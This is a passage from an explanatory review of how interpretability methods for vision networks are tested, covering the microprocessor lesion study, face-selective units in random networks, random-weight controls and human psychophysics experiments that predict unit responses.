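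The results cover only neurons whose responses the twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. Lad and colleagues did not show the generated pictures to monkeys. The V4 twin uses an adversarially trained network, the kind that worked best for controlling real neurons in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, so its predictions are more credible than most. But the captioning model, the image generator and the twin were all trained on similar photographs, which may be why their outputs agree. An experiment on the animals would settle whether the descriptions hold for the real neurons.

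In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) also turned neural activity into sentences, but their aim was to describe the film a mouse was watching. They trained a network to convert recordings from the mouse visual cortex into the input format of a model that describes images. The sentences matched the film better than a random caption only when the network received recordings from about 30 neurons in V1, or 50 to 100 in higher visual areas. The method can therefore describe roughly what a mouse is looking at, but only from a population of neurons.

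## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

MAIA returns a label for every unit it examines, whether or not the unit responds to anything a person could name. A convincing label is stronger evidence that a unit has a clear function if the method rarely produces such labels for units without one. Suppose a method produces convincing labels for 95% of units that have a clear function and 90% of units that don't. If half of all units have a clear function, a convincing label raises the chance that a unit has one from 50% to only 51%. If the method produced convincing labels for just 5% of the units without a clear function, the chance would rise to 95%.

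Philosophers of science call a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes Bowers and colleagues' argument that the evidence for networks recognising objects the way people do is remarkably weak, and that only severe tests can improve it. Researchers can't measure a method's error rate on units whose function is unknown, but they can try the method on a system they understand, such as MAIA's synthetic neurons or a computer chip, or on one with nothing to find, such as a network with random weights.

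### A chip that runs three video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect, which made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow to play them on and had no joystick, so the recordings cover ten seconds of each game starting up.

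Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead to this description.

The lesion experiment forced one transistor at a time to stay on and tested whether each game still drew its first frame. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 still perform small steps of arithmetic and logic that any program can use. If *Donkey Kong* happened to be the only game that subtracts before its first frame, forcing on a transistor needed only for subtraction would stop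 only *Donkey Kong*, and a researcher who didn't know the chip's design might mistake it for a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

For the tuning curves, the researchers treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted the rate of these impulses against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak. The researchers knew from the design that the five transistors they present have no direct connection with brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the transistors' activity change between stages of the game.

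| Other analysis | What it returned | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "cell types" | There is physically only one type |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Almost none between pairs, but strong coordination across the group, as in real neurons | The interactions are very simple |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves and differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
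| Granger causality (whether one region's past activity helps predict another's) | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence goes both ways |
| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

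Several of these results are true, but a researcher without the chip's design could not have told them from the misleading ones, and none of them shows that the chip reads, decodes and executes instructions in sequence. Jonas and Kording therefore concluded that the analyses fell well short of a satisfying understanding, even with complete and noiseless data. They thought lesions would have revealed more if they could have controlled the code and, for instance, made the chip repeat one mathematical operation. A theory would also have helped, since someone who expects an adder can search for one. They describe the study as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods, so a more careful experimenter might do better.

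### Is a chip a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study before its publication. When Jonas presented it at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience said they had had the idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) quotes Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and they change as they learn. A chip runs any program on the same hardware, whereas in the brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and agreed that current methods might never explain how the brain computes.

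*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, considers how this objection applies to artificial networks. Engineers design the levels of a computer separately, so that people can work on the chip or the games without thinking about the other. As a result, there is little reason to expect a transistor's activity to correlate with anything on the screen. Training, by contrast, ties a network's units to its final output, because the algorithm adjusts every weight according to its effect on that output. The essay suggests that this is why researchers find many units in trained networks that respond to recognisable things, and can steer a network by changing those units.

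This objection is a good reason not to apply the chip results directly to convolutional networks. A transistor's role in a game depends on a program stored elsewhere, while a unit's weights are fixed after training and are themselves part of the program. Lesions also had larger effects in the chip. For 44% of the transistors, removing just that one stopped every game, whereas removing one unit from a trained network usually has little effect on overall accuracy. But tuning curves can still mislead in convolutional networks, as unit 113's did in AlexNet.

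### Using artificial networks to test the tools

Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, shares the worry behind the chip study but proposes artificial neural networks as a better test system. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that neuroscientists check whether a method is mathematically sound and gives interesting results, but rarely whether it leads to correct explanations. Scientists can't rely on their own sense of having understood something, because misunderstanding often gives the same pleasure, a point Lindsay takes from the philosopher Carl Craver.

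It is hard to say what should count as understanding. A perfect simulation isn't enough. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites Gao and Ganguli's observation that researchers can simulate artificial networks completely and still agree that they don't understand them. Lindsay looks for a simplified account of the steps by which a system transforms information, roughly Marr's algorithmic level. The account must also lead to new experiments and survive them, which Lindsay calls experimentally validated understanding. A method applied to a network can then have four outcomes:

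1. The results are null or impossible to interpret.
2. The results give some intuition but do not suggest a specific experiment.
3. The results suggest an experiment, but the experiment does not confirm them.
4. The experiment confirms them.

Lindsay's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits covered in several kinds of visual noise. The researcher uses demixed PCA to try to separate a layer's activity into patterns that vary with the digit and patterns that vary with the noise. If this succeeds, the researcher deletes the noise patterns from the layer. The analysis passes if the network then classifies digits more accurately. By this standard, the tuning of unit 113 reaches the third outcome. The account of InceptionV1's curve detectors reaches the fourth, because a circuit built by hand from that account reproduced most of their behaviour.

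Lindsay suggests using many networks to test many methods, including tuning measurements, representational similarity analysis and several ways of reducing a population's activity to a few patterns. Researchers should choose the combinations in advance and report every result, including failures. Some methods are poor candidates. Studying noise shared between neurons, for example, would require adding noise to a network that has none, and the results would depend on how the researcher added it.

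Unlike Jonas and Kording, Lindsay doesn't want a system whose workings are already known. Someone who knows the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and test data with a simple built-in answer favour methods that find simple answers. This is a weakness of synthetic neurons. But confirming an account by experiment also has a weakness, because the researcher may choose an experiment that a wrong account would pass too. Deleting noise patterns is a good test because deleting the wrong patterns would probably lower accuracy. It therefore makes sense to use systems whose workings are known to measure how often a method is wrong, and systems whose workings are unknown to find out whether it works on something like a brain.

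The completed tests that Lindsay cites come from separate studies, not from a planned programme. Several of them, including those by Morcos and colleagues and by Leavitt and Morcos, found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Lindsay's own group found units that responded only to certain objects, then traced the flow of information through the network. These units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* Removing such a unit could still cause a large loss on a single class, as removing AlexNet's bed unit did. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested representational similarity analysis on networks with feedback connections. The measured similarities partly reflected network features unrelated to function, while an analysis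 of how activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

In 2023 Lindsay and David Bau, one of the creators of Network Dissection, made the case again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. They ask what such tests could reveal about networks and brains, but think the lessons about the tools matter most. Lindsay's lab describes this testing as ongoing. Marc Coutanche objects to the comparison with biology in *The term 'model organism' should be reserved for biological systems*, a November 2026 essay for The Transmitter. He argues that calling networks model organisms could distort funding and ignores the explanatory value of shared evolution. Lindsay's argument largely avoids this objection, because a network is a fair test of a method as long as it meets the method's assumptions, even if it doesn't work like a brain.

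### Face-selective units without training

The simplest test case is a network with random weights, because it has learned nothing. The researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the analysis. Any result that also appears in the random network cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned. Pospisil and colleagues used this control for AlexNet's shape tuning, and Klindt and colleagues used it for their directions.

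In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) showed 100 untrained AlexNets with random weights grey images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. Face-selective units were almost absent from the first two layers and made up about 0.5% of each later layer. Their average selectivity was similar to that of 158 face-selective neurons from monkeys.

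Chance alone would produce far fewer face-selective units than the researchers found. They used a threshold of 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the 43,264 units had a preference, about 43 should pass that threshold, and only about half of those would favour faces. The selected units, as a group, also responded more to faces from four new sets of images. Scrambling the faces removed the effect, so the units were not simply responding to eyes or skin texture. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell faces from other images using one network's 465 face-selective units, and it did nearly as well as a classifier that used the whole layer.

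XDream produced face-like images for these units. This is weak evidence on its own, because XDream's generator had learned from photographs. But the researchers also built images without a generator, by adding up blurred light and dark spots in proportion to each unit's response, and these looked like faces too.

The two localiser studies from 2026 found no robust selective units in untrained networks. The difference in criteria may explain much of the disagreement. A p-value threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a $t$ of about 3.3 in a large sample, less than half the value Dipani and Ratan Murty required. Many of the untrained units probably have real but weak preferences.

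Random weights can produce a preference for faces. If faces differ from other objects in which of eight regions are light and which are dark, a unit with a random positive or negative weight for each region has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the whole face layout. Among 40,000 independent units, about 156 would match. Their preference for faces is real and extends to new faces. It comes from the layout of faces and from an architecture that computes many different weighted sums.

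Baek and colleagues found evidence for an explanation of this kind. Faces are not unique, since 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had selective units. In the network with 465 face-selective units, 772 units responded most strongly to horns. Classes whose images produced similar activity in the layer tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. The result therefore concerns the architecture and the images, and it bears on the debate over whether animals are born with face-selective neurons. It would be an error only if someone used the same units to claim that training had taught the network about faces.

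After training on ImageNet with extra face images, the network had fewer face-selective units than before, but they were more selective and better at detecting faces. After training on images without recognisable faces, both selectivity and face detection were worse than in the untrained network. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), an earlier abstract, reported face-selective units in an AlexNet with shuffled weights. Shuffling is a useful second control because it keeps the same weights and randomises only their arrangement.

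### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity appeared to track the photographs' emotional content, because the researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases in artificial networks, in which common interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

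| Method | What it returned for random networks |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output | Maps that still look plausible |
| Probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a layer's activity | High accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features that seem interpretable |
| Circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of components that produce a behaviour | Many circuits that contradict each other |
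| Causal abstraction, which matches a network's activity to a proposed algorithm | Successful matches |

This evidence shows that a recognisable result, from any method, is not enough to establish that an interpretation is correct. Much of the evidence comes from language models, so it does not give an error rate for vision methods.

The remedy starts with a number $T$ that measures how good the explanation is, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ random ones, then works out

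$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with } T\ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}$$

Suppose a trained network has 400 face-selective units and each of 20 random networks has fewer. Then $\hat p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of the random networks have 400 or more, $\hat p$ is 4/21, or 0.19. The choice of $T$ can change the result. Baek and colleagues' network trained with extra faces would fail a test based on the number of face-selective units but might well pass one based on how well those units detect faces.

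The salmon paper applies the test to BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far more accurately than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies of the model. This doesn't mean that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment, because the words themselves carry a lot of it and much of that survives random processing. In a test on place names, a different language model's final layers encoded geographical location significantly better than random layers did, but much of the information was already present in the model's input.

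Besides randomising the whole network, researchers can randomise a single part of it, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy, using each control to answer a different question. A finding can hold up against a comparison with a random network and still only restate what is already known. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* estimates that more than three thousand studies of brain networks over a decade had this kind of problem, because researchers did not compare their discoveries with models that included existing knowledge.

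Random controls cannot show which of several equally well-fitting explanations is right. The salmon paper gives a small example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is on or off, and the output is on if either unit is on. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it. A alone, B alone, and both together all pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. The researcher can then switch A on while the input is off. The output turns on, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Switching on B instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. When researchers cannot find an experiment to separate the remaining explanations, the paper recommends that they report all of them, except in exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

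### From a selective unit to a mechanism

An untrained network can contain units that respond selectively to faces, even though it has learned no mechanism for recognising them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out what a researcher has to establish to get from the claim that a unit is selective to the claim that it belongs to a learned mechanism. The table applies their general principles to a unit that responds to faces.

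| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The preference does not depend on how it was measured | Other images, other measures of selectivity and suitable controls |
| The single unit is the right thing to study | Tests of whether other units, or a direction across many units, explain the behaviour as well or better |
| The network uses the unit's response | A change in later layers or in the output when the researcher alters the response |
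| The unit performs a particular operation | Correct predictions of what an intervention will change and what it will leave alone |
| The unit works with other parts in a particular way | Interventions on several parts, separately and together |
| The account holds more generally | Repetition in networks with other random starting weights, training data or sizes |

A successful classifier does not establish the third claim. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that decoding can reveal whether information is present in a form the decoder can use. The rest of the network may not use that information. For example, Baek and colleagues' classifier could decode faces from a network that had never learned to use information about them.

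Ablation can show that the network uses a unit, but not what the unit does. If removing a "snow" unit lowers accuracy on ski resorts, the unit might respond to snow or to any bright, smooth area. A researcher can test these explanations by measuring the unit's response to white sand and to snow in shadow. The effect of an ablation also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted singing, while birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the immediate disruption did not prove that the region was essential for singing.

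To find out how parts work together, researchers need to compare interventions. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor area on each side of the brain predicts what the animal will do. In 2016, Li and colleagues found that when they briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. They needed both results to show that the two sides are partly redundant and that either can restore the other.

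Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to establish every claim or researchers to work through the claims in a fixed order, and they set no threshold for how much evidence is enough. A researcher who applies their last principle may have to start over. In language models, a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. If two vision networks trained from different random weights recognised faces by the same steps but with different units, a list of face-selective units would describe only one of them, so an explanation that covered both would have to describe the steps.

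## Whether people can predict a unit after seeing the results

A feature visualisation or a row of photographs is useful only if the person looking at it learns something true about the unit. Researchers often check this by asking people whether the pictures make sense to them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at pictures for each feature and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked if it was interpretable. This measures whether people feel they understand a unit, which they can do even when they have misread it.

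Asking for a prediction is a stricter check. The method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception by collecting many simple judgements. For instance, a psychologist can find the faintest light a person can see by flashing the light in one of two time intervals, asking the person which interval it was in, and counting the correct answers. For artificial networks, a participant studies evidence about a unit and then predicts how the unit will respond to new images.

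### One trial from start to finish

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well people can predict the responses of units in the middle of a network. Each unit was a channel of InceptionV1, and its response was the channel's average activity over all positions.

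Suppose a unit responds to the rims of cups and pans. In a trial, the right side of the screen shows nine reference images that excite the unit strongly, in this case synthetic images full of tilted ovals. The left side shows nine that excite it as little as possible, such as patterns of upright stripes. Two new photographs, a saucepan and a picket fence, appear in the centre. One comes from the top of the unit's response range and the other from the bottom, and the participant has to decide which one excites the unit. Someone who notices the ovals will probably see the pan's rim and choose the saucepan. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 next to the chosen photograph to show how confident they are, and then learns whether the answer was right.

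Without any reference images, participants scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the two central photographs alone were not enough to identify the answer.

### Photographs help more than synthetic images

In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly in 82% of trials after seeing synthetic images and in 92% after seeing top natural images. The synthetic images clearly helped, but people made more than twice as many errors with them. With natural images, participants also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the natural images only as a baseline.

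A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many reference images people saw:

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One that excites the unit strongly | 64% | 73% |
| Nine that excite it strongly and nine that excite it least | 72% | 91% |

Photographs also did better in the two other arrangements tested. The table's last row uses the same arrangement as the first experiment, where people shown synthetic images answered 82% correctly. The score for synthetic images therefore varied considerably between experiments, while the score for photographs hardly changed. Units that earlier researchers had chosen as especially interpretable were not significantly easier to predict than random ones, so bias in choosing published examples is probably a minor problem.

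The test images were also photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but the experiment then provides little evidence about whether people can learn something from synthetic images that they cannot learn from photographs.

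### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of synthetic images value them mainly as a way to separate cause from correlation. If the images do this, a person who has seen them should be able to predict how a unit's response changes when someone covers part of a photograph.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels over part of it. One copy had the square where it lowered the unit's response most, and the other had it where it lowered the response least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Each of the 323 people recruited online saw only one kind of reference image. The table also includes two simple rules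 that ignore the unit.

| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Nine photographs, or five photographs and four synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| Rule: choose the copy in which the main object is more visible | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy in which the square hides less contrast | 63% |

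People scored about 7 or 8 points higher with the synthetic images than with no images, but the synthetic images had no significant advantage over any of the alternatives. People do fairly well at this task without knowing anything about the unit, because units tend to respond to objects, and covering part of the sky with a square rarely changes the response much.

The test may be too hard to separate the methods clearly. Two of the researchers who designed the task did all the trials and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Their scores were still near 70%, so nine reference images of any kind may not contain enough information to do much better, and a real difference between methods could fail to show up. A square of fixed size is also imprecise, since it can cover half the face along with an eye. There is therefore good evidence that synthetic images give no large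 causal insight, but weaker evidence on whether they give a small one.

In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Klein, Brendel and Wichmann used a matching task to find an upper limit on what synthetic images can convey. Participants matched five sets of photographs with visualisations of the units that the photographs excite. Random pairing gets one in five right on average, compared with one in two when choosing between two images. The researchers concluded that the visualisations do not sufficiently explain the units.

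### Nine networks and no gain from scale

All of these units came from a few older networks, and there were reasons to expect newer networks to be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it could give each feature its own unit instead of mixing several in one. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, which might mean they rely on more familiar features.

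*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested both ideas with the same trials as Borowski and colleagues. It compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random, and at least 63 people completed 40 trials each, so every unit had about 30 judgements. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

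With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. The researchers found no practically relevant gain from more parameters, more training images or a newer design. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs did slightly worse. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared them. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50's synthetic images significantly more useful, though still less useful than photographs. This improvement fits the finding that adversarially trained networks also produce better images for controlling real neurons.

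### A program in place of the participant

Testing every unit in a network with human participants is too expensive. For GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units, it would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the participant with a program that compares images using DreamSim, a measure of similarity tuned to human judgements.

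Let $E^+$ be the reference images that excite the unit most and $E^-$ those that excite it least, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a test photograph $q$ and a set of references. If $q^+$ is the test photograph that excites the unit and $q^-$ is the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

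The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly a difference affects that probability, and the researchers chose it to match a small part of the human data. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

For this task, the program is a very good substitute for a person. Its score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results for individual units. Each human result comes from only about 30 answers, so chance variation would limit the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick the units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 that should be easiest and hardest, then tested them on 236 people. People did best on the predicted easy units, worse on random units, and worst on the predicted hard ones.

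The researchers applied the automated measure to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54). Much of the difference in scores came from a minority of units that scored near chance. In a ResNet-50 they trained themselves, the score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell while accuracy kept improving. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colour and later replaces them with more complex ones.

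The same network scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its random units respond to colour. A high score means only that the images that most excite a unit look alike and differ from those that excite it least. A network can get a high score without having learned a useful feature, so the control with random weights is as necessary here as for other methods.

### Solving a trial by elimination

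The terms in the program's formula can also be grouped in a different way:

$$\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)\big]+\big[s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

The first bracket is positive if the correct photograph looks more like the exciting references than the wrong photograph does. The second is positive if the wrong photograph looks more like the least exciting references than the correct one does. Suppose the saucepan, which is the correct answer, has a similarity of 0.60 to the exciting references and the fence 0.35, so the first bracket is 0.25. If the fence has a similarity of 0.40 to the least exciting references and the saucepan 0.30, the second bracket is 0.10. If the exciting references contained no information, the first bracket would be zero, but the second would still favour the saucepan. A person can likewise choose the saucepan because the fence resembles the stripes on the left, without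 knowing that the unit responds to rims. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said the left-hand images were important in their decisions.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured how much this shortcut matters. They repeated trials from the 2023 comparison for two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the exciting references with photographs that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 in how strongly they excited the unit. These photographs carry almost no information about what excites the unit, so participants who relied on them should have scored 50%. But 62 participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 participants scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

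| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 comparison | 83% | 80% |
| Score with almost uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the room left above the baseline | 23.0 / 40.0 = 57.5% | 26.4 / 46.4 = 56.9% |

ResNet-50 led ViT-B/32 by 3 points in the original scores, but ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points after each network's baseline is subtracted. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task cannot be used to compare networks.

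The conclusion is sound, but the reversal itself depends on how one makes the correction. Imagine that a participant either understands a unit and answers correctly, or doesn't understand it and falls back on elimination. If $k$ is the share of trials with understanding and $b$ is the baseline, the score is $k+(1-k)b$, which gives

$$k=\frac{\text{score}-b}{1-b}$$

By this calculation, shown in the last row of the table, the two networks are practically equal. Sampling error also makes the reversal uncertain, because the uncertainty in the two baselines alone gives the 3.4-point lead a margin of error of about 3 points. The control experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer either network, and it casts doubt on other small differences between networks in such tests.

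The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is better supported. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single exciting reference, participants had no left-hand images to use for elimination, and they still scored higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (64%). The 2024 comparison of units and directions by Colin's group used the layout with both strong and weak references, so elimination may have affected its scores as well.

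### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that have no wrong alternative to eliminate. They applied these tasks to six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions.

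The researchers tested features (directions found by sparse autoencoders) instead of single units. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most to each network's classification, giving 1,677 photograph-feature pairs per network. For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where it responds in those photographs. After excluding people who failed practice trials or attention checks, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

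In the pointing task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. A heatmap of that photograph determines the score. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with values below the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

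If the share of pixels below the average, $p_\mu$, is 60%, a click on a pixel that beats 90% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4, or 0.875, and a click on one that beats only 30% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but this is only approximately right, because a click at a random position scores 0.75 − 0.5$p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.45 here.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of each feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. There was no answer key, so the researchers used two indirect measures, plausibility and agreement. They measured plausibility with an image-text model that scored how well a description fit the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. The researchers measured agreement with a language model that scored how similar different people's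 descriptions of the same feature were.

| Network | Pointing (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

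All four foundation models did worse on pointing, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, which is about the same size. The size of the gap depends partly on the heatmaps, which are estimates. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about 6 points to 1.4.

Features that respond in a small, well-defined area were easier to understand. Networks with more such features did better on all three measures, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. This makes sense, since a person can learn more from a heatmap that highlights only a dog's ear than from one that covers half the picture.

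Colin and colleagues also report that a network's performance on standard tasks doesn't predict how interpretable it is, but six networks are too few to establish that. For example, plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with performance at dividing images into labelled regions, which is strong but not statistically significant in such a small sample. The negative correlation in the 835 networks scored by machine is better evidence that more accurate networks are somewhat harder to interpret, although that score allows answers to be reached by elimination. Neither study suggests that improving a network's performance also makes it more interpretable.

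People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated at only about 0.3 with plausibility and agreement. If researchers had asked only whether features seemed clear, they might have ranked DINOv2 first. Confidence is not always misleading, since Borowski and colleagues' participants were both more confident and more accurate with photographs, but researchers have to measure accuracy too to find out when it is.

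Automated scores can disagree in the same way. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had one language model explain a feature from written captions of image patches. Another then used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature responds to each patch of new images. They checked the resulting score in a user study, then compared it with the usual measures for sparse autoencoders, such as how few features are active at once and how much their directions overlap. The usual measures did not correlate with one another or with the new score. The machine interpretability score was checked against people on only one task, so it too may fail to predict how people would do on others.

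### Extreme responses and ready-made images

Most of these experiments test only the extremes of a unit's responses. In the 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme test photographs for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with captions. They kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. In a collection of 1.2 million photographs, about 12,000 would excite the unit more than a photograph at that level. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Scores with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and the units that were easiest to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme photographs.

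The researchers argue that the harder test is fair because the units' responses tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top that might indicate a different kind of behaviour. But a unit that responds strongly to one pattern and slightly less strongly to another could produce an equally smooth distribution. People may therefore have failed either because they misunderstood the feature in the reference images or because the unit also responds to something those images don't contain. Either way, a good score at the extremes doesn't show that people understand the unit's whole tuning curve.

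The pointing task relies less on extreme responses, because the researchers chose the photographs before the features. But participants only have to say where a feature responds, not whether or how strongly it responds. If a feature responds to a dog's ear and a participant thinks it responds to the dog's head, many of their clicks will still land in the right area. Adding photographs that do not excite the feature, and an option to answer "nowhere", would expose descriptions that are too broad.

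The tests also leave out most of what a researcher does with an unknown unit. A researcher decides which image to try next, as Hubel and Wiesel did with their slides and Cammarata and colleagues did when they drew rounded angles. Participants in the psychophysical studies only interpret images that someone else has selected. The covering task comes closest to an experiment, but Zimmermann and colleagues had people choose between two squares instead of placing their own, so that they could test many participants. A person could be poor at interpreting nine preselected images and still be good at working out what a unit does when allowed to experiment.

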